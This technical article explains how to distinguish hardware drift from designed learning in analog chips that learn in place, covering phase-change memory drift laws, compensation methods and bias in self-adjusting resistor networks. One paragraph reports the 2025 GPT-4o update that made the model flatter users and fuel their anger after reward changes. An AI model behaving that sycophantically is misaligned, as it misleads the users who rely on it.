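# Telling hardware drift from learning in machines that learn and repair themselves in place

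## What counts as drift, learning and repair

Hardware drift is a change in what a device stores or computes that results from physical relaxation, wear or component error and that the device's learning rule did not specify. Every electronic device drifts to some degree. Drift seldom affects software on an ordinary computer, because programs and data are stored as digits and engineers can restore them from a copy. Some proposed artificial intelligence (AI) systems would instead store what they learn in the physical state of one particular device, and would keep learning and repairing themselves throughout its working life. In such a machine, drift and learning can alter the same physical quantities.

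An imaginary underwater vehicle inspects pipelines under the control of an analog chip that adjusts itself after every dive. When new, the vehicle stayed one metre from the pipe and examined every joint. After two years it stays three metres away and skips some joints. It may have learned to do this because currents at those joints once pushed it against the steel, or the change may be a side effect of aging in the components that store its learned settings. How could its operator tell which? Have the vehicle's self-repair routines been correcting the aged settings or preserving them? And how could anyone have specified at launch what the vehicle must keep pursuing and refusing, when the parts that carry out the specification keep changing? This last question concerns value stability, meaning that what an agent pursues and refuses stays within stated limits over time.

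*Machines that know they are aging* (Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar, 2026) starts from a similar vehicle, also two years into pipeline work, with a worn battery, drifted depth sensors and a processor that runs hot. That vehicle's program is intact, but it still plans missions as if the hardware were new. The imaginary vehicle is harder to diagnose because the material that stores what it has learned is ageing too.

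### Weights as physical quantities

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, a large set of numbers that determine how strongly each unit influences the next. A digital computer holds these numbers as bits. An analog computer represents values by physical magnitudes such as voltages and currents (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026, *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*), so a weight can be the conductance of a memory cell, which is how readily the cell passes current. The current through a cell equals the voltage across it times its conductance, and the currents from cells joined to one wire add together. An array of cells can therefore use the weights where they are stored to do the multiplications and additions that a layer of the network needs, without moving data between memory and processor.

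Designs differ in how they store a weight. Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues (2026), in *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses*, store each weight as the difference between the conductances of two cells, because a conductance cannot be negative. Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks*, built a circuit of transistors that act as adjustable resistors, each with its conductance set by the voltage on a capacitor.

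No two cells on an analog chip are quite alike, and programming a cell to an exact value is difficult. A network trained in software therefore loses accuracy when engineers transfer it to the chip, and they cannot simply copy weights from one chip to another. According to Ulmann and colleagues, the model needs training, or at least fine-tuning, on the system that will run it. Even then, its weights may change during operation (conductance drift is the best-known form), so it needs periodic retraining or recalibration.

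In-place learning alters the physical parts that do the computing and keeps no separate master copy of the result. Dupuis and colleagues show how little record such learning can leave. Their rule works out only whether a weight should rise or fall, then sends one low-voltage pulse to one of the weight's two cells, without reading the cell before or after. In simulations that replayed the measured behaviour of 1,189 phase-change memory cells, the method reached 82.5 per cent accuracy on a set of house-number images with an average of 6.4 pulses per cell. Conventional training, also with single fixed pulses, needed 378 pulses for 82.2 per cent. Checking every write would be more precise, but it takes repeated pulses and reads at higher voltages, and wears the cells out sooner. A controller could log the pulses, but the log would not give the conductances, because each pulse changes a cell's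 conductance by an amount that depends on chance and on the cell's present state.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, gave computation of this kind its name in 2022. He had in mind a learning procedure that exploits unknown peculiarities of one piece of hardware, such as irregular connections between its units. The resulting weights, in the words that Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, quotes from him, are "only useful for that specific hardware instance", and the computation is mortal because "it dies with the hardware". Mortal computation is thus computation whose learned content works only on the hardware that learned it and is lost with that hardware. Hinton calls the ordinary arrangement immortal: the same weights run on any machine that behaves in the same way. (Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, have since enlarged the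 idea into a theory of systems that act so as to persist.)

Kleiner notes that the definition of mortal computation allows two readings. A mortal computation may be an ordinary one whose details no outside programmer happens to know, or it may exceed what the standard theory of computation describes. The first reading is enough here, because not knowing the details already makes drift hard to tell from learning. A mortal computation also need not drift, since a chip could hold weights that work on no other hardware and keep them unchanged.

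Mortal computation appeals to Hinton because it could save energy. In a 2022 interview with Radical Ventures, an investment firm that he has backed, he said that it may be the only way to run a network of a trillion weights on a few watts. Each machine would then have to learn for itself, and he compared a billion of them to a billion toddlers. An old machine could still teach a young one to imitate its outputs, but Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls this process "slow and painful".

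Today's leading AI models run on digital hardware and their developers can copy their weights exactly, so they are not of this kind. Kleiner classes all contemporary AI as immortal computation. Hinton's examples of immortal computation were GPT-4 and Gemini, which can run as many identical copies and pool what the copies learn. Questions about drift in mortal machines concern laboratory circuits, small chips, simulations and unbuilt designs.

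### Cause, rule and harm

Three separate questions apply to any change in a learning machine: what caused it, whether the learning rule specified it, and whether it does harm. Designed learning means only the change that the intended learning rule makes in response to data or feedback, whether or not the result is good. Hardware drift is not always bad either, so the effect of a change is not enough to tell whether it came from learning or hardware.

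Some drift does no harm to the task in training, though it can harm performance on other tasks. In the smallest circuit that Dillavou and colleagues tested, two adjustable resistors had to produce one target voltage. Many pairs of settings do so, and they form a line when one setting is plotted against the other. After training had brought the circuit to this line, a small constant error in the electronics slowly pushed the settings along it while the output stayed close to its target. Movement along the line is an example of a free direction, a change in parameters that does not affect performance on the task in training. When the experimenters returned to a task the circuit had learned earlier, the same movement had spoiled the circuit's performance on it.

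Useful drift is harder to find. The nearest case is *Intrinsic-Noise Consolidation* (2026), an experiment on BrainScaleS-2, an analog chip whose circuits imitate neurons. A network learned one task and then a rotated version that interferes strongly with the first, while the chip's electrical noise disturbed each training step. The training rule used a barrier around the old memory to constrain the random wandering. With this rule, the network retained a memory that a matched control lost, but it scored lower on the new task, at 46.6 per cent against the control's 64.0. *Intrinsic-Noise Consolidation* presents the result as a proof of concept, from a single run at one setting. It is also a borderline example, because the noise helped only through a rule designed to exploit it. Dillavou and colleagues suggest that a little uncontrolled bias might help a network to generalise, but they leave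 the idea for future work.

One well-documented case of harmful designed learning comes from a digital system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behaviour to a combination of changes, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held flattery in check. Its account involves no hardware fault. Training pushed the model towards responses that scored well, as its designers had intended, but the scores were a poor measure of good behaviour.

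A faulty learning circuit can combine learning and hardware drift in a single update. The circuit of Dillavou and colleagues learns by comparing the voltages across each resistor when the network runs freely with those when the trainer nudges its output towards the right answer. The difference determines how much charge flows onto that resistor's capacitor. Once the answer is right, the difference vanishes and learning should stop. But the chip that computes the update has an output error of about 5 millivolts, so charge keeps flowing. Every update is therefore the sum of the change specified by the learning rule and an unwanted change, and the capacitor stores only the total. By the definitions above, the unwanted change is hardware drift. It enters through the learning mechanism and only while learning is switched on, so an observer who watched for changes outside training would miss it.

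Besides adding a slow push, such errors can reverse an update. *Physical Neural Networks Need Nonlinearity, Amplification, and Suppression for Learning* (2026) analyses a related circuit in which imperfect logic gates introduce a bias of roughly 0.003 volts. Under some combinations of voltages, the bias has this effect, and learning slows or goes backwards. An earlier simulation study, *Supervised learning in physical networks* (2020), treated errors in the signals that feed a learning rule separately from wandering of the stored parameters. The distinction matters for repair because refreshing the stored values does not fix a circuit that will write the same error again.

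The size of a hardware error's immediate effect is a poor guide to the harm it does over time. *TrainSDC* (2026), a study of hardware errors in the training of large language models, found that some errors fade as training proceeds while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage. In the pipeline vehicle, a small fault in the first month might therefore account for more of its present behaviour than a large one last week.

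### The missing saved copy

Investigators can use experiments to separate the effects of hardware from those of learning in a digital model. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they sometimes computed wrong results without reporting an error. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both, with the same setup and order of instructions. Healthy machines gave exactly the same results as one another, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

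The comparison showed that during initial training, the weights on the faulty machines moved away from those of their healthy twins, even though the loss, a measure of the model's error that is usually used to track progress, stayed similar. During fine-tuning, most of the faulty machines produced models of similar quality to those from the healthy ones, but on some the loss jumped, and in certain cases the fault ruined the weights completely.

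Saved states also make repair simple. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) describes a method that flags suspicious updates and recomputes the latest training step. It worked on models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. OpenAI used a saved state to correct a fault unrelated to hardware, putting the previous version of GPT-4o back into service in about 24 hours.

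If the pipeline vehicle were digital, its operator could use the same method. Comparing the launch-day weights with the present ones would show only the size of the change. To find the cause, the operator would load the old weights onto a healthy machine and replay two years of recorded dives, including any random numbers used in training. If the replay ended at the vehicle's present weights, the learning rule had produced the caution from that experience. Any difference would be due to the hardware. The copy could not show whether the caution is good for inspecting pipelines, and tests might not either, since OpenAI's pre-launch tests had also generally looked good.

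Each step of this procedure is difficult on an analog chip that learns in place. Even if the operator measured every conductance at launch, the effect of each one depends on the amplifiers, thresholds and connections around it, which also age. Hinton similarly said in the Radical Ventures interview that a brain's connection strengths would be of no use without its wiring, its delays and the way each neuron responds to its own recent activity. A replay on a second chip would differ from the first chip's history from the start, because the chips differ. A replay on the original chip would run on aged parts and overwrite the evidence. The lack of a saved copy therefore makes the chip harder to diagnose as well as to restore.

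In *Hinton*, a forum post about Hinton's proposal, the gears to ascension (2023) objects that he overstates the lack of a copy. One could scan a chip, convert the scan into settings for another, and then train the second to imitate the first. The result would be inexact, but closer than imitation alone could achieve. The objection is fair, though nobody in the discussion demonstrates the method, and it makes copying a matter of degree. An approximate copy can expose only drift that is larger than its own error, so it would miss the early stages of slow drift. Even a digital model that had only learned to imitate the vehicle at launch would be worth keeping, since it could show that the behaviour has changed, though not why.

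### Repair and its standard of correctness

Self-maintenance is any process by which a system counteracts its own deterioration, whether or not it identifies the cause. A vehicle that retunes its steering until it holds a straight course again has maintained itself, even if nobody learns whether a thruster or the chip had aged. Any such process needs a standard of what counts as correct, and the source of that standard is important.

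A recent fault-protection scheme illustrates this, although its weights are digital. *RobustNCL* (Putra, Zhou and Shafique, 2026) simulates a network that learns new tasks after deployment while particle strikes flip bits in the memory chip that holds its weights. For each layer, the system records the lowest, highest and most frequent weight of the clean model. Whenever it fetches a weight from memory, it treats any value outside the recorded range as faulty and replaces it with zero, the nearer limit or the most frequent value, depending on the variant. The best variant kept accuracy within half a per cent of a fault-free model, and for one of the learning methods it did so even with five faulty bits in every 10,000.

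Putra and colleagues keep the replacement values in radiation-hardened memory so that particle strikes cannot corrupt them. After each new task, the system updates these values using statistics from the newly trained weights, because learning may legitimately move weights outside the old range. But a fault that leaves a weight inside the range passes the check. The next round of training then starts from the wrong value, and the statistics collected afterward partly reflect the fault. The method coped well with the scattered bit-flips used in the experiments. A slow decline in all the conductances together would be harder to handle, because each update could record a little more of the decline as normal.

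Entrenchment occurs when self-maintenance treats a drifted state as correct and preserves it. The safeguard would be an external reference, a standard of correctness that the agent's own changes cannot alter. Hardened memory is not an external reference if the learner rewrites its contents. The range recorded before deployment would be one if nobody ever updated it, but the repair routine would then also undo any learning that moved a weight outside that range. Such a routine could remove the pipeline vehicle's caution whether it came from drift or from two years of hard experience with currents.

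Chin and colleagues propose estimating the health of the vehicle's battery, sensors, memory and processor from models of how materials fail. These models' predictions do not depend on what the vehicle has learned, though Chin and colleagues concede that their accuracy varies with the conditions of deployment. As its condition declined, the vehicle would simplify its reasoning and shorten its plans. The researchers also warn that a system which changes its own decisions in response to the inferred state of its hardware may make choices that its designers neither foresaw nor authorised. They want explicit, auditable criteria for such changes, with human oversight wherever possible.

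## Phase-change memory chips: drift that follows a known law

Drift is easier to tell from learning in phase-change memory (PCM) because engineers can predict fairly well how an untouched cell will change. Each cell holds a tiny amount of an alloy, usually of germanium, antimony and tellurium, between two electrodes. The alloy conducts well when it is crystalline and poorly when it is amorphous, with its atoms disordered as in glass. A short, strong current pulse melts the alloy around the narrower electrode. The melted alloy then cools too quickly to crystallise and leaves an amorphous plug in the path of the current. Gentler pulses warm the plug and let crystals grow back into it. A larger plug lowers the cell's conductance, which pulses can set almost continuously over a more than hundredfold range. Each weight is again the difference between two such cells.

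The plug does not stay as the pulse left it. Its conductance falls even when the cell sits idle, and Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, describe the fall with a formula:

G(t) = G(t₀)(t/t₀)^−ν

Here t is the time since programming, G(t₀) is the conductance at an early time t₀, and ν (nu) is the drift exponent, which sets how steeply the conductance falls. The exponent averaged about 0.06 in their cells. It varies from cell to cell and is higher for amorphous material than for crystalline.

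Under this law, a cell loses the same proportion of its conductance each time its age grows tenfold. With an exponent of 0.06, it loses 13 per cent between its first second and its tenth, and another 13 per cent between its first day and its tenth. The usual explanation is that the rapidly cooled plug slowly relaxes into a more stable arrangement of atoms. The law is a fit to measurements, and it can describe a large array well without predicting how any one cell will drift.

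Suppose two cells have the same conductance one second after programming, and their drift exponents are 0.03 and 0.07. After a day (86,400 seconds), the first cell keeps 86,400^−0.03 of its conductance, or about 71 per cent, and the second keeps 86,400^−0.07, or about 45 per cent. Multiplying both by 1.72 restores their average but leaves the first 22 per cent too high and the second 22 per cent too low. No single factor can correct both, because their ratio would stay at 1.58 to 1. If the difference between the two conductances represented one weight, that weight would drift in a day from zero to about a quarter of either cell's original conductance. Someone who read only the final values could mistake this change for learning.

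### Correcting a network that has stopped learning

In 2020 Joshi and colleagues measured how such drift affects a working network. They trained ResNet-32, an image classifier with 361,722 weights, in software on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. During training they added random errors to the weights so that the network would tolerate imprecise cells. They then wrote each weight onto two cells of a prototype chip, checking and adjusting the conductances, and read all the cells back at intervals over a day. Software ran the network on the values from the chip, so the experiment tested the chip as a memory and left out some of the errors that analog arithmetic would have added.

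The network classified 93.75 per cent of the test pictures correctly 25 seconds after programming. Without correction for drift, its accuracy fell to 10 per cent, no better than guessing, within about 1,000 seconds. According to the drift law, an average cell would have lost only about a fifth of its conductance in that time. The loss did so much harm because the weights shrank together and signals no longer passed properly from layer to layer.

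Global drift compensation deals with this shared part of the loss. At the start, the controller works out the total conductance of some columns of cells in each array and stores the figure in digital memory. Later, while the array is idle, it applies a known voltage V to every row and measures the total current from the same columns. Without drift, that current would equal the voltage times the stored total. The ratio between the two is the fraction of conductance that remains:

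α = measured current / (V × stored total)

The controller then multiplies the array's outputs by 1/α until the next calibration, without adjusting the cells. For the two cells in the example above, α would be 0.58.

With this correction the network stayed above 92.6 per cent for the whole day. The method measures the loss directly, so it needs neither the drift law nor a clock, but it does need the stored total as an external reference. That total is a valid reference only if the network has stopped learning. If further training had strengthened many of the weights, the current would have risen, and the controller would have scaled the outputs back down as if the training were a fault.

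Cells that drift at unequal rates stay out of proportion after the rescaling, so accuracy still declined slowly. A second method from Joshi and colleagues reduces the effect. Between layers, the network adjusts its signals to a standard average and spread, using figures from its training. The method runs 2,600 training pictures through the aged network and uses the results to update those figures. On the weights from the chip, it kept accuracy above 93.5 per cent over the day. This method uses the pictures as its reference, so somebody has to store them, and they must still resemble what the network will see in use.

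Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA+*, object to the storage that those pictures need, and prepare all their corrections before the chip enters service. They designed their method for resistive memory (RRAM), a different technology. In the model of RRAM drift that they use, conductances shift by an average amount that grows with the logarithm of time, and they also scatter more widely. The method adds a small digital correction to each layer, so that the output becomes

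y = W(t)x + b ⊙ (B(d ⊙ (Ax)))

where x is the input, W(t) stands for the drifted weights, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry. A and B are fixed random matrices that serve every layer at every age. Only the two short lists b and d are specific to one layer and one age.

To find b and d for a given age, Dong and colleagues simulate drift to that age many times with new random draws, and train the two lists to restore the right answers while everything else stays fixed. They then move on to an age half as great again. They train a new set only where accuracy would otherwise risk falling below a chosen floor. In service, a timer selects the set that fits the chip's age. Their simulations gave these accuracies, in per cent:

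| Network and task | No drift | One day | Ten years | Ten years with VeRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, pictures in 10 classes | 92.2 | 87.3 | 68.5 | 92.0 |
| ResNet-20, pictures in 100 classes | 68.8 | 35.2 | 9.1 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-50, pictures in 1,000 classes | 76.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 70.3 |
| BERT-base, spotting paraphrases | 90.1 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 90.1 |

Nobody has yet observed such a chip for ten years, but the group measured its own RRAM cells for a week, and simulations based on those measurements also came close to the drift-free accuracy. Because b and d come from many random draws, they suit a typical chip of a given age and don't reflect any particular chip's history. The method also assumes that nobody rewrites the cells after deployment, so that they all have the same age.

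### How learning restarts the drift clock

In-place learning breaks that assumption with every update. Nandakumar, Boybat and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Learning in Spiking Neural Networks with Phase-Change Memory Synapses*, write the drift law in a form that shows why:

G(t) = G(t₀)((t − tₚ)/(t₀ − tₚ))^−ν

The new symbol, tₚ, is the time of the cell's latest programming pulse. Each pulse restarts the drift, which is fast at first and then slows. Cells updated at different times during learning are therefore at different stages of drift, even when they sit side by side on one chip.

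Nandakumar and colleagues trained a network of 177,408 PCM cells to turn a recording of a voice spelling out "IBM" into pictures of the three letters. Its units signal with spikes, brief events like the impulses of neurons, and the network had to produce 987 of them at the right moments. Each connection used eight cells, four on each side of the subtraction. Each update went to only one of the four, in rotation, so even the cells within a single weight were last programmed at different times. Software calculated the updates, and the chip applied them without checking the result. After training, the network produced 85.7 per cent of the spikes within 25 milliseconds of their targets, compared with 98.9 per cent for the same training with precise digital weights.

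Once training had stopped, a single correction worked fairly well again. Over the next four and a half days, drift lowered the accuracy by 70 per cent. Scaling every conductance by one factor, which depended only on the time since training, cut the drop to 13.6 per cent. Waiting helps because differences in when the cells were last pulsed matter less as time passes. Suppose two cells with an exponent of 0.06 each have the same conductance one second after their latest pulse, but one is pulsed an hour later than the other. One second after the second pulse, the older cell has only 61 per cent of the newer one's conductance. A day after the first pulse, the two are within half a per cent of each other. A machine that learns throughout its working life never has such a period without pulses, because some of its cells have always just received one.

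An operator who knows a cell's own exponent and the time of its last pulse can take a fresh reading and use the drift law to calculate the conductance just after that pulse. An average exponent would be less accurate, as the two cells with exponents of 0.03 and 0.07 show. Either way, the calculation recovers only the drift since the last pulse. The cell also drifted between earlier pulses, and each new pulse acted on whatever conductance the drift had left. To divide the whole change into drift and learning, an operator would need a reading before and after every pulse, for every cell. The method of Dupuis and colleagues takes no such readings. A controller that took and stored them would recreate much of the digital copy that in-place learning was meant to avoid.

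Even a full write history would not cleanly separate drift from learning, because the learning rule works out each update from the network's actual errors, some of which were caused by drift. Part of what the network learns therefore compensates for drift, and would itself become an error if an engineer removed the drift. The operator of a pipeline vehicle with a PCM chip could calculate how far an untouched weight should have faded, but that calculation would not show whether the fading, or the learning that responded to it, had moved the vehicle away from the pipe.

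Pausing the learning helps to identify drift in PCM cells because they keep drifting during the pause. In the learning circuit of Dillavou and colleagues, by contrast, the bias acts only while training is on. Any lasting trend in a PCM cell's conductance during a pause is drift, so an operator could use the pause to estimate each cell's drift exponent. The estimate would hold until the next pulse changed the cell's state.

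Some designers use drift deliberately. Many learning rules rely on an eligibility trace, a short-lived mark on a connection that has recently been active. When feedback arrives a moment later, the marks determine which connections are credited. *Analog Alchemy* (Demirağ, 2024) presents PCM-trace, which uses the drift of specially made PCM cells to make the mark fade. A second version combines several cells to give the traces a wider range of values. Because the learning rule requires this decay, it is part of designed learning, and only a departure from the intended rate of fading would count as hardware drift. An observer therefore has to know a chip's design to tell whether a falling conductance is a fault.

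### Language models under noise and drift

Language models are well suited to studying how drift affects values, since developers train many of them to refuse certain requests. However, much of the research on running them in analog memory concerns static noise, meaning errors that arise during programming and then stay the same, such as a cell set slightly off its target. Drift grows with time and, in PCM, weakens many weights together. A network can tolerate static noise and still fail under drift, as the uncorrected classifier of Joshi and colleagues did.

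Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, simulated 11 networks on PCM and tracked their accuracy over time. When BERT-base, an early language model, judged whether two sentences meant the same thing, its error rate was 14.6 per cent on digital hardware, 16.0 per cent an hour after programming and 18.4 per cent after a year. The error rate of a speech-recognition network rose from 11.8 to 28.2 per cent within the first hour but reached only 29.1 per cent after a year, which suggests that imperfections present early on caused most of the increase. After retraining with simulated hardware errors, five of the 11 networks stayed within 1 per cent of their digital accuracy for at least an hour.

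More recent language models also need correction. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) reports results on four sets of multiple-choice questions for PCM and RRAM one day after programming. Unmodified models scored close to chance in most settings. A correction that requires no retraining raised accuracy by 28.1 percentage points on average. With 6- or 8-bit readout circuits, it brought two of the larger models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, within 4 points of their digital scores. Smaller models remained further behind. A single measurement after a day cannot separate the loss caused by drift from the loss present from the start. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) also adapts existing language models without full retraining, but leaves tests on physical hardware to future work.

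The harm from static errors depends partly on how a model uses its weights. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of generating text on a cluster of 16 flash-memory chips, which did the large matrix multiplications while digital hardware did the rest. Most language models write one word or word fragment at a time and cannot revise it, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Diffusion language models fill in a masked text over many rounds and can leave uncertain words until later. On school-level mathematics problems, the conventional Llama-3-8B fell from 74.8 per cent correct to 51.2 per cent on the analog chips, while the diffusion model LLaDA-8B fell from 70.2 to 62.8 per cent. LLaDA's relative loss shrank from 40 per cent with 64 rounds to 4 per cent with 512, but the time and energy required rose roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

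Noise can also affect the KV cache, where a language model keeps intermediate results for the text so far. Feng, Zhou and colleagues simulated this noise using measurements from hundreds of chips (*Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems*, 2026). Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 11.06 to 33.91 on average over nine models. Keeping the first few entries and the most recent ones in digital memory brought it back down to 11.95. Errors in the cache last only while the model is working on that text, whereas an error in a weight affects every later use.

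All these scores measure outputs, and a model can produce the same output in more than one way. *ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2027) examined the inner workings of a small image classifier under simulated static noise. The classifier is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and its attention values determine which parts of a picture it draws on. Ordinary noise training rewards only correct answers. On pictures that the noise-trained network and the noise-free original both classified correctly, the ten patches that received the most attention in each network overlapped by only 18 per cent on average, yet the noise-trained network's mean confidence was 90 per cent. When Yao and colleagues also trained a network to match the original's attention, the overlap rose to 36 per cent and mean confidence fell to 68 per cent.

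The comparison mixes two causes, because noise training changes the weights before the simulated hardware disturbs them. Some of the change in attention may therefore come from designed learning. Attention is also only one part of what a transformer computes. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat correct answers as proof that the processing behind them is unchanged. Yao and colleagues report only perplexity for language models, so it remains open whether the same thing happens in them.

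These language-model results cover question answering, mathematics and text prediction, but not refusals or any other behaviour related to values. Someone may have measured refusals on drifted hardware elsewhere, but accuracy on other tasks would be a poor substitute for that measurement. In simulations by Dong and colleagues, one day of drift lowered ResNet-20's accuracy by about 5 percentage points when it sorted pictures into ten classes and by 34 points when it sorted them into a hundred. Drift could similarly leave a model's general knowledge almost intact while weakening its refusals, or the reverse. To find out, researchers could program a model that refuses harmful requests onto PCM, then measure its refusals and general accuracy on the first day and again after a month, with and without global drift compensation. They would also need to run the model with static errors of similar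 size, to separate the effects of aging from those of imprecise programming.

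## Self-adjusting resistor networks: drift produced by the learning circuit

In a contrastive local learning network, the electronics that carry out the learning rule also cause drift, whereas a phase-change cell drifts whether or not the chip is learning. Each connection sets its own resistance using only the voltages at its two ends, which it compares between two states of the network. Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Without a Processor*, built such a network with 32 adjustable resistors. It learned the exclusive-or function, which indicates whether two inputs differ, in about five seconds. A computer applied the voltages, read the output and switched learning on and off, but did not calculate any of the resistance updates.

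### How the network trains itself

Each adjustable resistor is a transistor whose conductance K depends on its gate voltage G:

K = S(G − V_T − V̄)

S is a constant, V_T is a threshold of about 0.7 volts, and V̄ is the average of the voltages at the transistor's two ends. A capacitor holds each gate voltage, and these 32 voltages are the network's weights. A user applies input voltages at some points of the network and reads the output at another, where the voltage settles within about a microsecond.

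To compare two states at once, the builders made two copies of the network and joined each pair of matching transistors to one capacitor, which keeps their gate voltages equal. The free copy receives only the inputs. The clamped copy receives the same inputs, and the trainer also holds its output nearer to the right answer, called the label. A small circuit beside each pair then changes their shared gate voltage:

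ΔG = t × A(V_F² − V_C²)

V_F and V_C are the voltage drops across the transistor in the free and clamped copies, t is how long learning is on, and A is a constant set by the components. If the drop is larger in the clamped copy, the rule lowers the gate voltage. The transistor then conducts less, and the drop across it in the free copy tends to grow towards the clamped value.

### Switching between two tasks

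In their later study of imperfection, Dillavou and colleagues alternated between two tasks, training the network on each for half of a fixed period, until the network's behaviour became regular. In one experiment the tasks were the two classes of a classification problem, and in another each task was a single input with its desired output. A precise simulation of the network would find gate voltages that satisfied both tasks and keep them.

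The real network's gate voltages kept changing as it trained on the two tasks in turn. Its classification errors stayed roughly constant when the period was 0.2 seconds, but when the period was 3 seconds, the error on each task grew while the network trained on the other, and kept growing after the error on the current task had levelled off. Across all periods, the combined error was low and flat for short cycles, rose for intermediate ones and flattened again for long ones. The low-error range ended at a period of about 18 milliseconds (the network's characteristic learning time) multiplied by the number of training examples. The distance the gate voltages moved in half a cycle rose in proportion to the period over several orders of magnitude, then levelled off.

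This loss resembles catastrophic forgetting in digital networks, in which learning a new task overwrites an old one. In these experiments, however, learning the second task did not require losing the first.

In the small circuit, which has two adjustable resistors, each task has a line of equally good settings. The two lines cross at a point that satisfies both tasks, and a perfect learner would end there. The real circuit's settings moved quickly to the current task's line and then slid along it. When the task changed, they jumped to the other line and slid along that one, so their path over a whole cycle looked like a bow tie. They left the crossing even when the experimenters started them there. In long cycles they slid until a gate voltage reached the limit of its range, which is why longer periods eventually made no difference.

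### The bias equation

Dillavou and colleagues explain this movement by adding a constant error to the learning rule:

dG/dt = −γ ∂C/∂G + B

G now stands for the list of all gate voltages, and γ is the learning rate. C is the contrastive function, the power dissipated in the clamped copy minus that dissipated in the free copy. The first term moves the gate voltages in the direction that lowers C, towards a state in which the copies agree. B is the bias, a list with one unwanted push for each resistor.

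Close to a solution G*, the slope of C grows in proportion to the distance from G*, and the equation becomes

dG/dt = −M(G − G*) + B

The matrix M describes how sharply C curves in each direction, scaled by the learning rate. Because C has a minimum at G*, none of its curvatures there is negative, but some can be zero. Let g be the distance from G* along one direction, with curvature m and bias b. The solution is then

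g(t) = b/m + (g(0) − b/m)e^(−mt) if m is positive, and g(t) = g(0) + bt if m is zero.

In a curved direction, the gate voltage settles slightly off target, where the pull of learning balances the push of the bias. In a direction of zero curvature, called a free direction, learning exerts no pull, so the bias moves the voltage at a steady rate until something else stops it.

Suppose that M = diag(50 per second, 0), so the trained task constrains the first gate voltage and leaves the second free, and that the bias on each is 2 volts per second. The constrained voltage settles 2/50 = 0.04 volts off target, and gets within 1 per cent of that position in 0.1 seconds. In the same time, the free voltage moves 0.2 volts, with no effect on the trained task. It would cross the circuit's working range of about 5 volts in 2.5 seconds of training.

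Now add a second task with the opposite demands, so that M = diag(0, 50 per second), and let the same pair of settings solve both tasks. Once training has alternated for long enough to become regular, the equation gives these values, in volts:

| Period | Setting needed by the task just trained: distance off target | Setting needed by the other task: distance off target | Distance travelled in half a cycle |
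|---|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.003 |
| 20 milliseconds | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.028 |
| 200 milliseconds | 0.041 | 0.241 | 0.283 |
| 2 seconds | 0.040 | 2.040 | 2.828 |

Every entry would be zero without the bias, which makes the distance travelled proportional to the period, as in the experiments. In short cycles, training on each task pulls its setting back before the bias has moved it far, and both errors stay small. In long cycles, the task just trained does slightly better than before, while the other gets much worse.

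To test the equation on the small circuit, Dillavou and colleagues first measured the bias. They trained the circuit on one task for a long time and recorded how fast the gate voltages drifted along that task's line. This gives only the part of the bias along the line, so they repeated the measurement with the other task and combined the results. With this measured bias and a separately measured learning rate, the model matched the errors and distances closely without further fitting. It predicted the exact shape of the cycles less well, probably because the real bias changes with the state of the circuit and the real learning rule is not linear.

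Another pair of tasks had no common solution. Even a perfect learner would move back and forth between such tasks, and the bias added a slide along the second task's line. The model again fitted well, but this time the experimenters took part of the bias from the cycles themselves, which makes the test less independent. An operator who sees a machine lose one skill while it practises another therefore cannot attribute the loss to the hardware without knowing whether any setting could support both skills.

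### How the experimenters identified bias

The paths were smooth, and the circuit returned to the same cycle wherever it started, which suggested a systematic push. Random noise would have made the paths jagged and different on each run, and a randomly wandering setting covers a distance that grows with the square root of time rather than in direct proportion to it. The experimenters also changed the bias deliberately by reconnecting one resistor from the original design to a single gate. This resistor leaked charge whenever learning switched on or off. The measured bias was (2.9, 4.7) volts per second without the resistor and (−0.3, 2.0) volts per second with it.

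Cycling alone would have been weaker evidence, since sound hardware can cycle too. Stern, Dillavou and colleagues (*Physical learning beyond the quasistatic limit*, 2021) used an earlier network whose resistors had 128 fixed settings. Each update had to move a resistor one step up or down, so the network tended to jump between two states indefinitely. Its error also oscillated when the resistors changed faster than the voltages could settle.

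Dillavou and colleagues traced the bias by estimating how much each imperfection could contribute. Mismatches of about 1 millivolt between the free and clamped copies would change a gate voltage by roughly 0.3 volts per second, and errors in measuring the voltage drops would have a similar effect. The 5-millivolt output error of the chip that computes the update would change the gate voltage by 2.3 volts per second, close to the measured drift. The chip's specification gives the likely size of this error but not its direction, which varies from chip to chip, so nobody could correct each resistor in advance. Measuring the bias and subtracting it is possible, but the bias also depends on the state of the circuit, so the measurement would need repeating in each new situation.

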